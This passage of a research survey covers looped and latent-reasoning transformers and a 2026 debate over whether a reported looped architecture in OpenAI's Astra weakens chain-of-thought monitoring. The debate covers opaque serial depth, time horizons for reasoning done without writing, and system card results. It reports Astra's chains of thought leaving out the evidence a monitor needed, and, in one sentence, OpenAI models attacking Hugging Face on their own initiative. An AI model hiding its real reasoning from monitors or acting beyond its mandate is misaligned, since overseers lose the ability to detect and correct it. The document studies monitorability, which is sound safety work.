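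| Method | GPT-2 | Llama 1B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 19.1 | 28.8 | 38.3 |
| CODI with SIM-CoT | 42.6 | 56.1 | 62.3 |
| LOTUS | 44.1 | 57.3 | 70.0 |
| Written reasoning | 42.7 | 58.4 | 71.5 |

CODI with SIM-CoT matched written reasoning in GPT-2 but trailed it by 2.3 points at one billion parameters and by 9.2 at three billion. Both methods improved as the models grew, but written reasoning improved more.

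However, this gap appeared on the kind of problem the models had trained on. On three other sets of math problems, the three-billion-parameter model averaged 62.8% with CODI and SIM-CoT and 62.1% with written reasoning. Written reasoning still scored higher on the hardest set, GSM-Hard, at 17.0% to 14.6%. So there is good evidence that earlier silent methods fell behind on GSM8K, but not that they did so on mathematics in general.

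### LOTUS

LOTUS adds 150 blank positions after the question, in six blocks of 25 that each stand for one step of a solution. The whole model then loops over these positions six times. Each loop adds the previous loop's output to the blanks' original vectors, much like input injection in an equilibrium model. After the last loop, the model writes its answer while attending to the 150 hidden states. This method is both vertical and parallel, in the terms of *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*.

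Written solutions enter the training directly. Suppose a solution has the steps "3 × 4 = 12" and "12 + 5 = 17". After the last loop, the first position in block 1 has to predict "3", the second "×", and so on, while block 2 has to predict the second step. The training loss is

error on the answer + λ × error on the written steps,

where λ sets the weight of the steps. When the model is in use, it never turns these positions into text. Still, it learned what to put in them from written solutions, token by token.

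Fan and colleagues also trained a version using only the error on the answer. It scored 63.3%, 25 points higher than the same Llama model trained to answer immediately. In Coconut, by contrast, leaving out the gradual replacement of written steps had eliminated the whole gain. So a model with loops and blank positions can learn a good deal without seeing worked solutions during this training. But Llama had already been trained on a huge amount of text, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn to reason without any text.

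The two versions differed by seven points in accuracy, but they differed much more in how readable their hidden states were. When Fan and colleagues decoded those states, the top choice was the right token of the written solution 71% of the time in the full version and 9% of the time in the version trained only on answers. The readability came from the training signal, and silent loops don't provide it automatically.

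The full version's states also contained steps from solutions it had not seen. When a problem had a second valid route to the answer, numbers found only on that route were among the top five choices at some position 64% of the time. As with Coconut, this suggests that the model represents more than one option but doesn't show that it compares them.

Accuracy rose from 14.6% with two loops to 52.6% with four and 70.0% with six, with a separately trained model for each loop count. The models with two or three loops did worse than one that answered immediately. Adding a seventh loop at test time lowered accuracy slightly, to 69.3%.

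On a single processor, LOTUS's silent phase took 133 milliseconds, while writing out the reasoning took 339. The difference was larger when the solutions used full sentences instead of bare equations. In that test, LOTUS scored 68.1% and written reasoning 68.4%, but LOTUS took 141 milliseconds and written reasoning took 964.

### A looped workspace for writing programs

*From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, October 2026) introduced LLoCoT, a model trained with written solutions. A separate network compresses each solution into 64 vectors, none of which has to match a particular word or step. LLoCoT runs Qwen3-1.7B twice over 64 blank slots and learns to predict these vectors, feeding its estimate from the first loop into the second. The researchers call it non-autoregressive because it produces all 64 vectors together rather than from left to right.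 The model then writes a program in the usual way.

On four sets of programming problems, the original model averaged 57.3%, compared with 62.7% after training on answers only, 63.2% after training on written reasoning and 63.6% for LLoCoT. The looped model matched the one trained on written reasoning, but written reasoning had added only half a point over answers alone, so the loops had very little to replace. Looping more didn't help either. A simpler version averaged 62.9% with one loop, 63.2% with three and 61.7% with eight.

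LLoCoT was faster. Its silent phase took 0.06 seconds, compared with 2.47 seconds for writing out the reasoning. The saving over the whole task was proportionally smaller, 11.5 seconds compared with 15.2, because both models spent most of their time writing the program.

### Small recursive puzzle solvers

Coconut, LOTUS and LLoCoT all learned from written solutions. Several small networks from 2025 trained instead on puzzles and their finished solutions, both represented as grids.

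The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM, was the first to attract wide attention. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) describes it as a 27-million-parameter network with a low-level and a high-level transformer module, each carrying a hidden state from step to step. The original paper, *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), introduced a set of very hard Sudokus called Sudoku-Extreme. A good conventional solver has to guess and backtrack an average of 22 times per puzzle in this set, compared with 0.45 times in a recent handmade collection. The paper also tested HRM on ARC-AGI, in which a system has to infer a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one.

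ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI, tested HRM itself and published the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* in August 2025. According to a summary, *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*, HRM scored 32% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 2% on the second. The two-level design performed little differently from an ordinary transformer of similar size. Most of the gain came from an outer loop that refines the answer over repeated rounds. A later network, the Tiny Recursive Model, replaced the two modules with one and kept the refinement loop. ARC Prize reports that it scored about 45% and 8% on the two versions, respectively, with about 7 million parameters.

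The scores in *Generative Recursive Reasoning* support the importance of repetition. Networks that predicted the solution in one pass got 0% on both Sudoku-Extreme and ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek-R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning, also got 0% on Sudoku-Extreme, but it is a general model, while the small networks were trained on exactly this type of puzzle. On ARC-AGI, Gemini 3 Pro scored far higher than the small networks, with 75% on the first version and 31% on the second.

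Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, looked more closely at how HRM solves Sudokus. It sometimes failed on a puzzle with a single empty cell, which any step-by-step method would fill at once. This may partly be because such easy puzzles are very different from its training data. On harder puzzles, the answer suddenly became right at one step instead of improving steadily. Ren and Liu also found several fixed points, so the network could settle on a wrong answer as well as the right one.

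They conclude that HRM seems to guess. They therefore increased the number and quality of its guesses by varying the training data, changing the form of the puzzle and combining several trained copies. Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 55.0% to 96.9%. Settling many times from different starting points can evidently be enough for a network to do very well at a task that seems to call for deliberation.

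### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has greatly improved written reasoning, but the developers of Ouro got nothing from it. A common method is GRPO, in which a model writes several solutions to each problem and a program checks the final answers. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Each solution then gets an advantage,

(score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores.

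If two of eight solutions are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes every token in the right solutions more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely.

Written reasoning suits this method because each step is a choice between tokens with known probabilities. Different attempts can produce different reasoning, and the scores show which reasoning worked. Ouro's loops involve no such choices and always produce the same hidden states from the same text, so there is no alternative silent reasoning to score. Training still changes the loops, but only through their effect on the output token.

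Ouro's developers thought that their software and a lack of room for improvement were to blame. Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, suggest another cause, which is that GRPO rewards only the last loop directly. For a token in a solution, it adjusts log *p*₄, where *p*₄ is the token's probability after the fourth loop. Their method, RLTT, replaces this with

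ω₁ log *p*₁ + ω₂ log *p*₂ + ω₃ log *p*₃ + ω₄ log *p*₄,

where the weights ω add up to 1. Suppose the token's probability is 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 after the four loops. GRPO has little left to improve, since 0.9 is already high. RLTT also pushes up the 0.2 and the 0.5, so the model learns to reach the right token sooner. Williams and Tureci took the weights from Ouro's exit gate, but equal weights worked about as well.

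One stage of Ouro's training used competition math problems, with only the final answers as feedback. This stage used no written solutions, but the model had already learned to write out its reasoning and continued to do so. The table shows results for the 2.6-billion-parameter version. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
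| None | 75.6 | 13.3 | 18.7 |
| GRPO | 79.0 | 16.7 | 19.7 |
| RLTT | 86.0 | 33.3 | 38.4 |

GRPO helped this looped model a little, but RLTT helped much more. Much of the difference comes from the limits on written text, which were at most 3,072 tokens in these tests. On MATH-500, RLTT led GRPO by 36 points with a limit of 1,024 tokens, but by only 9 points with a limit of 4,096. Ouro's developers had reported 64.7% on AIME 2024 for the same model before any of this training, presumably with much longer solutions. RLTT clearly trains Ouro to finish sooner, but it is unknown whether it would raise accuracy when the model can write as much as it needs.

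Training with RLTT made solutions much shorter, though Williams and Tureci stress that they never rewarded short solutions. There was still some pressure to be brief, because training cut solutions off at 2,048 tokens and any solution without a final answer scored zero. Training with GRPO under the same limit shortened solutions less.

After RLTT, the model scored 81.2% on MATH-500 with two loops and 86.0% with four. RLTT trains every loop to predict the same next token, so successive loops refine one prediction. It does not directly train early loops to hold intermediate results that differ from that token. An earlier method, which Williams and Tureci describe, decoded Huginn's intermediate states into text and relied on another language model to grade them. It raised Huginn's GSM8K score by about four points.

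### Carrying the hidden state along with the text

Looping and written reasoning can also complement each other. When Yang and colleagues trained a two-loop LoopCoder to write out its reasoning, the gain on difficult benchmarks was larger than the sum of the gains from looping alone and writing alone. Looping alone added less than ten points. Yang and colleagues suggest that writing breaks a problem into steps, while the second loop improves the computation behind each step.

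Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, combine text with hidden states in another way. Their model, from August 2026, writes ordinary tokens, but each new position receives both the last token and the hidden state that produced it. If *h* is that hidden state and *e* is the token's vector, the input to the first layer is

(*W*ₕ*h*) × σ(*W*ₑ*e*),

multiplied entry by entry, where *W*ₕ and *W*ₑ are learned matrices and σ again keeps each number between 0 and 1. The token thus acts as a set of valves on the hidden state. If the first factor is (4, −2) and the valves are at 0.9 and 0.1, the input is (3.6, −0.2).

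Coconut replaces tokens with hidden states, whereas this model keeps both. Unlike a looped transformer, it runs each layer only once per token, so it adds less than 1% overhead when generating text. The longest possible chain of computation is still the number of layers times the number of tokens, but results can now pass from the top of the stack to the bottom without being converted into a word. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes written reasoning harder to monitor.

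Training is harder because each position needs the finished hidden state of the one before, and processing the tokens one at a time would be far too slow. Instead, the researchers ran the model over a whole text in the normal way, moved every final state one position to the right, and ran the model again with these states as extra input. Two or three passes came close enough to token-by-token processing. The researchers used extra passes only in roughly the last quarter of training, and most of the material was ordinary text rather than worked solutions.

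After instruction tuning, a billion-parameter model trained with extra passes on 200 billion tokens scored 67.9% on GSM8K. A standard model scored 62.9% with the same data and 68.4% with twice as much. Because of the extra passes, training the first model took as much compute as training a standard model on 256 billion tokens. A rough interpolation puts a standard model with that much compute at about 65%, which would reduce the advantage from 5 points to about 3.

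Before the instruction training, the model often wrote shorter solutions when it used the extra channel. The effect was weaker after that training, or when the prompt contained worked examples. Wang and colleagues suspect that such examples teach the model to go back to writing out every step. They propose ways to use reinforcement learning with this design but haven't tested them.

It may be better to take the hidden state from slightly below the top of the stack. In *Attention Latent Feedback*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the seventh of eight blocks worked better than the last in one model, as did the eighth of ten in another. They suggest that the final state is specialised for choosing the next token, which the next position receives anyway. Their own design lets every part of a layer read the previous position's results from the same depth and above. It predicted text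 better than the full-bandwidth design at all three model sizes they tried, up to 4 billion parameters.

### What a fair test would hold constant

LOTUS saves time, but it does much more arithmetic than a model that writes out its reasoning. Its six loops over 150 positions make 900 position updates. Hao and colleagues counted about 25 tokens per written solution for GPT-2 trained on math problems from the same source. If Llama's solutions are about as long, LOTUS does roughly 36 times as much arithmetic in its silent phase. With the same amount of arithmetic, a model that writes could produce 36 solutions and choose the most common answer, which is often more accurate than a single attempt. Fan and colleagues didn't test this. LLoCoT's whole run took about 1.6 times as much arithmetic as written reasoning.

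A fair test would therefore fix the total number of operations per question, counting every loop and every blank position, and compare accuracy at several budgets. Models that use more operations per token would get lower token limits. On AIME 2026, Ouro with RLTT solved 8 of 30 problems and Qwen3-4B with GRPO solved 1, both with a limit of 3,072 tokens. But Ouro uses 2.63 times as many operations per token, so Qwen could generate about 8,000 tokens with the same number of operations.

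Time should be measured separately, because loops can update many positions at once, which written reasoning can't do. The tests of LOTUS and LLoCoT both ran one question at a time, which leaves much of the processor idle. On a busy server, other users' questions would fill that idle capacity, and the extra arithmetic would take more time.

The two models should also start from the same base model and get the same amount of training and the same written solutions. Otherwise a difference in data could be mistaken for a difference between silent and written reasoning. Writing should help a lot on the chosen problems, as it does on GSM8K for the larger Llama model but did not on the programming tests for LLoCoT. Finally, the test needs a version with pause tokens and the same training schedule, because this control accounted for most of Coconut's advantage on ProsQA.

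## September to December 2026: the Astra report and the measurement of unwritten serial computation

On September 1, 2026, *The Information* reported that Astra, OpenAI's GPT-6 model, uses recurrent depth. Nobody outside OpenAI can download Astra and count its loops, as anyone can with Huginn or Ouro. The dispute that followed was largely about how to judge such a model from the few figures its developer publishes.

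### The report and the reply

According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post from the next day, the article compared Astra's design to Huginn's. It also mentioned that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the model's written reasoning legible.

Many safety researchers were alarmed. Hashim quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) collected other reactions. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the design "potentially reckless". He pointed out that when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative in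 July, reading their chains of thought was one of the few ways to find out what had happened.

Others worried more about the precedent Astra set than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, said other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. He asked for an industry standard with careful technical specifications.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours. He wrote that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". This depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations between a model's input and its output. Pachocki added that monitoring through written reasoning was fragile and getting worse, but for reasons unrelated to architecture.

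Pachocki had helped to warn about this kind of change. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-authored the 2025 paper on monitorability by Korbak and colleagues. That paper recommends that developers consider how their design decisions affect monitoring.

### What OpenAI has confirmed

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's statement |
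| Its written reasoning is shorter and less informative than its predecessor's | OpenAI's own tests |
| It runs some of its layers in a loop | *The Information*'s report |
| It runs three or four loops | A guess based on Pachocki's statement |
| Looping made it harder to monitor | An inference by outside researchers |

OpenAI has come close to confirming the looping. Kahn writes that Pachocki and several colleagues criticised the article for causing undue alarm, and said that OpenAI had limited its use of looping so that the model's reasoning stayed legible. But Pachocki's reply does not mention loops. A week later, *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) still treated the architecture as a rumour.

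Some early coverage also made looping sound more drastic than it is. Huginn, Ouro and Astra all write out their reasoning when asked, but Kahn writes that a looped model's only readable output is its final answer.

The guess of three or four loops comes from *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, which assumes that Astra's stack has at least half as many layers as GPT-4's. If GPT-4 has 100 layers (OpenAI has never published the number), Astra's effective depth could be anything from 50 to 200, and a 50-layer stack could loop at most four times. But if only part of the network loops, as Kahn reports, the number of loops could be higher. For example, 10 prelude layers, a 20-layer core looped nine times and 10 coda layers give an effective depth of 200. Pachocki's figure therefore limits the effective depth but only loosely limits the number of loops.

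### Opaque serial depth

In March, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) had introduced a measure that makes such statements precise. It defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a readable intermediate step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind break the network down into a circuit of very simple operations. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. Adding four numbers in pairs takes two steps, because the first two additions can happen at the same time. Counting layers would be simpler, but layers differ between architectures, and some do more work in sequence than others.

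They give the example of a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

| Part of the network | Operations in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply, apply a function | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply, add four numbers, apply a function | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| Output | Multiply, add four numbers | 1 + 2 = 3 |

The total depth is 9. Doubling the width of the hidden layers would add only one step to each sum, so depth mostly reflects how many operations happen one after another.

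A network's depth is officially defined as the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The definition excludes extremely large circuits, because a giant table of stored answers could replace almost any computation. Nobody can check every circuit, so researchers calculate the depth of one they know, which gives an upper limit on the official depth.

For Google's Gemma 3 27B and a text of *T* tokens, this limit is

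11,322 + 20 × log₂ *T*.

With 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens, the limit is 11,322 + 340 = 11,662. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that calculates such limits in seconds. Its results for the Gemma 3 models are about 28% higher than their hand calculations.

The next step is to decide which points in the computation people can read. In a standard transformer, every generated token counts as readable, so the longest opaque stretch is one forward pass, however long the chain of thought is. Other designs allow much longer opaque stretches. In the table, *L* is the number of layers, *D* the width of the hidden state, and *N* the number of continuous thoughts.

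| Architecture | Opaque serial depth grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | *L* × (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from token to token | (*L* + *T*) × log *D* |
| Coconut, if nobody can read its thoughts | *L* × *N* × (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Model with an unreadable memory that lasts between queries | No limit |

The first row applies to a looped transformer if *L* counts every repeat of a layer and each loop reads only the keys and values that the same loop stored for earlier tokens. If the loops share one cache, as they can in Huginn and Ouro, a chain of computation can run through all the loops at one token and continue in the first loop at the next, without passing through a word. Its length grows with the length of the text, as in Coconut. A developer who counted only the loops at a single token would miss this growth. Pachocki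 referred to the whole computation graph, which should include such paths, but he didn't explain how he had calculated its depth.

The result also depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma is a text diffusion model, which generates many tokens at once and refines them over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that its opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if people can't read what passes between the rounds, and 1.1 times if they can.

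### Redwood's rule for what counts as readable

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation where Greenblatt used to work, proposed a stricter rule for settling such questions. It published a first version on September 10, nine days after the report about Astra. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, set three conditions for treating a model's intermediate output as readable:

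- The model first learned to produce that output by imitating text or other material that people can understand.
- It can still output only tokens whose meaning comes from that training.
- Nobody has changed the model so that it uses the tokens to stand for some other kind of data.

Coconut fails the second condition because its thoughts can be any list of numbers. The third condition rules out a loophole in which a developer encodes hidden states as ordinary words. Reinforcement learning doesn't violate any of the conditions, even if it makes the text illegible in practice. Sheffield and colleagues accept this flaw because it lets a developer calculate the depth before training begins.

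For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives the approximate formula

number of layers × (4 × log₂ *D* + log₂ *T* + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. If the hidden state has 16,384 numbers (2¹⁴) and the text has 131,072 tokens (2¹⁷), each layer adds 56 + 17 + 17 = 90.

| Model | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| 60 layers, run once | 5,400 |
| 120 layers, run once | 10,800 |
| 60 layers, looped twice | 10,800 |
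| 60 layers, looped eight times | 43,200 |
| 60 layers, with the hidden state fed back over 1,000 tokens | 5,400,000 |

The last row describes designs such as the full-bandwidth transformer, which Redwood considers far more worrying than looping. No open model that writes out its reasoning has a depth above 17,000, and Redwood would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. The same formula gives Huginn a depth of roughly 10,700 with 32 loops and a text of 4,096 tokens, which is well within the range of ordinary models even though Huginn has more loops than any of its successors.

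Still, Redwood thinks a factor of two matters. Depth has grown so slowly in ordinary models that doubling it by looping would equal years of scaling. Redwood also describes a flaw in the definition of depth, which gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro a high value because of long chains of operations that involve very little computation.

### Is a limit of 100,000 operations too loose?

A measure of depth doesn't say how much depth is dangerous. Some time before the Astra report, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger had suggested a test for whether an AI system relies mainly on text. As *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* explains, a system passes if information never goes through more than 100,000 serial operations without taking the form of words or similar categories. Roger estimated that one forward pass of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, involves about 400 serial operations.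 The limit would therefore allow

100,000 / 400 = 250

loops through a stack like GPT-3's before the model had to generate a token.

Roger counts operations in much larger units than Redwood does. Roger's 400 operations for GPT-3 are about four for each of its 96 layers, while Redwood's formula gives 84 per layer, or about 8,000 in total. In Redwood's units, 250 loops would be about 2 million operations, over a hundred times the depth of the deepest open model. A developer could therefore stay far below Roger's limit and still build a model very different from today's.

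Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, argued that limits of this kind are much too loose. He predicted that OpenAI would defend looping by pointing out that the model still emits a token every so often, with only a shallow circuit between tokens. Irving had asked experts on circuit complexity about this argument, and they told him that limiting a circuit's depth rules out very little unless the limit is extremely low. If the depth is in the hundreds, he wrote, "this is a fake bound". He presumably meant hundreds of layers, since ordinary models already exceed hundreds of serial operations.

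The theorems on looped transformers support him. With Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, 80 layers are enough in principle for any connectivity problem people are likely to meet, so a limit of several hundred would exclude very few such problems. But the construction needs an impractical number of blank tokens, and training may never find such efficient methods. A depth limit constrains what a model could do in theory, so it has to be loose for most of what a trained model actually does. Researchers have to test a real model to find out how much it can do without writing.

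### How long a task can a model do without writing?

Ward, Gould, Woodruff and many co-authors report such a test in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They gave 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), questions from 43 benchmarks and prevented them from writing any reasoning before answering. The questions covered mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and several other areas.

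For each question, the researchers estimated how long a person would need with a calculator, pencil and paper. They then fitted a curve relating each model's success rate to the logarithm of that time. The time at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. For example, a model has a three-minute horizon if it correctly answers 80% of questions that take people 45 seconds, 50% of those that take three minutes and 20% of those that take 12 minutes.

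GPT-5.5's result was close to that. The horizon had doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. On the central estimate, it would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. An earlier study had found a doubling time of 182 days, about half as long, for agents that write out their reasoning on software tasks.

Ward and colleagues think that three minutes of unwritten reasoning may be enough for a single decision, such as whether to comply with an instruction, but probably not for complex long-term plans. Their estimates are rough because, for some benchmarks, another language model estimated how long humans would take, and some questions tested recall more than reasoning. Forcing a model to answer immediately may also make it perform worse than it could.

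The horizon doubled every 373 days for seven years, growing more than a hundredfold. Open models gained very little depth in recent years, so most of the recent increase must have come from models learning to do more with about the same number of steps. This supports Pachocki's claim that monitoring would be getting harder even without new architectures.

But adding layers does seem to help. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate from the same research, which its author doesn't consider very reliable, that models need only 1.3 times as many layers to double their horizon. Twice as many layers would then multiply the horizon by about six (1.3^2.6 ≈ 2, and 2^2.6 ≈ 6). Looped layers probably help less than distinct ones. If two loops are worth 1.38 distinct blocks, as Schwethelm and co-authors found for text prediction, looping a stack twice would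 multiply the horizon by about 2.3. Going by these very rough numbers, "within a factor of two" could still include a noticeable change in what a model can do silently.

### Equal depth or an adjustable dial

The main argument in OpenAI's defence is that a loop hides no more than ordinary layers do. Nobody reads the hidden state between layers 32 and 33 of a 64-layer model. If a developer replaces that model with 32 layers looped twice, overseers see the same amount of text and the model has the same number of steps between tokens. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* accepts this and adds that the looped model might be slightly easier to monitor, because sharing weights limits what it can compute.

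However, models with the same effective depth may differ in ability. Small looped models have learned some multi-step tasks more easily than ordinary models with the same effective depth, so the looped model might make better use of its 64 steps. Tools for reading hidden states may also work less well on the looped model, just as the Jacobian lens works less well at the boundaries between Ouro's loops.

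Greenblatt welcomed OpenAI's openness about depth but objected that Pachocki's statement would also be true if Astra had a "dial" for the number of loops, currently at a low setting. He asked whether OpenAI could run the model at much greater depth, perhaps after a little fine-tuning, and whether this would improve its performance. He also asked whether the design would make it natural to increase depth greatly in a future training run.

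To make an ordinary transformer deeper, a developer has to add layers and run them throughout training. A developer of a looped model can instead train it mostly with few loops and hope that it can use more later. Huginn's developers did something similar, rarely training it with more than 64 loops.

The published evidence suggests that such a dial would not be much use at present, since Huginn and Ouro gain little or get worse when they run more loops than in training. Some small models do better, and OpenAI may have unpublished methods. So the worry about future models is reasonable, but nobody has shown that a large language model can become much more capable just by running more loops.

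### What the Astra system card reports

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on September 3, reports that Astra is substantially less monitorable than earlier models. In the tests, Astra performed a task, and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint in the prompt had influenced its answer or which steps it had taken to solve a problem. OpenAI varied whether the monitor saw Astra's chain of thought, its actions, or both.

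When the monitor saw only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across most reasoning lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less. Astra's chains of thought often left out or played down the evidence the monitor needed, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. When Astra wrote longer chains, most of the gap disappeared. OpenAI had also found in an earlier study that longer chains of thought were easier to monitor.

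The gap remained in a few tests even at greater lengths. For example, adding a patient's opinion to one set of health questions changed Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought seemed independent of that opinion. A monitor with access only to Astra's actions did better than it had with the earlier model, but one with access to everything generally did worse.

The system card also says that Astra can do far more tasks than earlier models when OpenAI prevents it from reasoning in writing. These include tasks that require an immediate number, where the model can't move its reasoning into another part of its output. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggested that Astra's time horizon without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. On the trend that Ward and colleagues measured, that much growth would take about three and a half years. The two groups used different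 tests, so the comparison is approximate. But if the tenfold figure is even roughly right, Astra was a large jump above the trend.

OpenAI also measured controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. Low scores are reassuring, because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request is less likely to be able to disguise it. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. But when a task required written reasoning, Astra didn't seem able to hide that reasoning in unrelated text.

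OpenAI said it was still investigating the cause. Controllability had risen especially during reinforcement learning, and the company was "quite confident" that architectural changes did not explain the difference in controllability. It did not rule out architecture as a cause of the jump in unwritten ability, although it noted that controllability and unwritten ability had risen together.

Redwood Research drew a different conclusion from the same document. It considered the cause unclear but wrote that the public evidence was consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly. This claim is weak because the evidence is also consistent with a better-trained model of the same depth. To distinguish between the two explanations, OpenAI would have to compare models that differ only in whether they loop.

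### OpenAI's November study

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* appeared on November 10, 2026, with Pachocki among its authors. It examines four possible influences on monitorability: pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning, and training on text generated by other models. The researchers measured two proxies for monitorability, a model's ability to work without written reasoning and its control over the reasoning it does write.

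| Influence | What it can increase |
|---|---|
| Lower perplexity after pretraining | Unwritten ability |
| Some changes of architecture | Unwritten ability |
| Reinforcement learning | Controllability |
| Text generated by models | Controllability |

The researchers call both substitutes imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

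The study partly supports what Pachocki wrote in September, since pretraining, reinforcement learning and model-generated text can all make monitoring harder without any change of architecture. But it also names architecture as a cause of greater unwritten ability, so his remark that the trend did not depend on architecture was at best incomplete. The split between the two measures also fits the system card, because architecture could have helped Astra do more without writing even if it was reinforcement learning that increased its control over its reasoning.

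The role of loops is harder to isolate because perplexity also affects how much a model can do without writing. Text often gives a result without the steps that led to it, so a model that predicts text better has probably learned to do more of those steps in a single pass. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing, and argues that looping can increase this ability further. Looping lowers perplexity for a given number of parameters, and Saunshi and colleagues found that it can help more with mathematics than with predicting text. A looped model may therefore be able to do more without writing than an ordinary model with the same perplexity.

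The December 5 post calls for every leading developer to publish, as OpenAI has, how its models' perplexity relates to their time horizons without written reasoning. Plotting looped and ordinary models on the same graph would show whether looping adds anything beyond better prediction.

The UK institute has also been tracking the properties that make models monitorable in its tests before release. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. OpenAI says in Astra's system card that it will not accept a further decline in monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. It is studying ways to monitor hidden states directly, which would matter more if future models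 did more of their computation in loops.

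## Whether looping is deliberation

The experiments are compatible with very different conclusions, partly because people disagree about what counts as deliberating. One argument depends only on how a looped network is wired, so it would settle the question without an examination of the hidden states.

### The unrolling argument

Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice. If we copied the weights of those layers into layers 1 to 22 of an ordinary 44-layer network, and again into layers 23 to 44, the two networks would compute the same hidden states in the same order on any input. A probe would therefore give the same results on Nanbeige's second loop as on layers 23 to 44 of the ordinary network. Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, point out the same equivalence for looped transformers that pass each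 loop's output straight to the next.

The argument runs as follows:

1. A looped model with a fixed number of loops does the same computation as a deeper ordinary network.
2. One pass through an ordinary network is a reaction, however deep the network is.
3. One pass through the looped model is therefore a reaction too.

The conclusion also holds for a model with a halting rule. If the model can run at most 32 loops, we can unroll all 32 into a fixed network that includes a switch to copy the state forward unchanged once the rule has been met.

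Nanbeige is exactly equivalent to an ordinary transformer when unrolled, because each loop has its own cache. Huginn's loops share a cache, so unrolling the model over several tokens gives a feed-forward network, but not an ordinary transformer.

### Written reasoning unrolls too

In the graph puzzle, a 32-layer model writes about forty tokens before it answers. We can stack forty copies of its layers and insert a step between copies that picks the highest-scoring token and looks up its vector. If the model samples its tokens, we supply the random numbers as extra inputs. This gives a feed-forward network of about 1,280 layers that produces the same solution. For a million tokens, the network would have 32 million layers, which is still finite.

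Any computation with a limit on its running time unrolls like this, including a chess program that examines thousands of positions before it moves. Xu and Sato use the technique on both sides of their comparison, unrolling loops into a single circuit and replacing short stretches of written reasoning with circuits of constant depth. Saunshi and colleagues instead describe written reasoning as a loop that produces one new token on each pass.

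The argument therefore proves too much. If unrolling a process showed it to be reactive, nothing with a time limit could deliberate.

Some people accept a conclusion close to this. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues that standard definitions of reasoning don't fit what transformers compute. It describes language models as implicit Markov kernels, here meaning rules that turn the current text into probabilities for what comes next. This view is consistent, but it gives no reason to treat loops and text differently. It also isn't clear that the description excludes much, since the chess program turns its current state into its next one too, while comparing moves.

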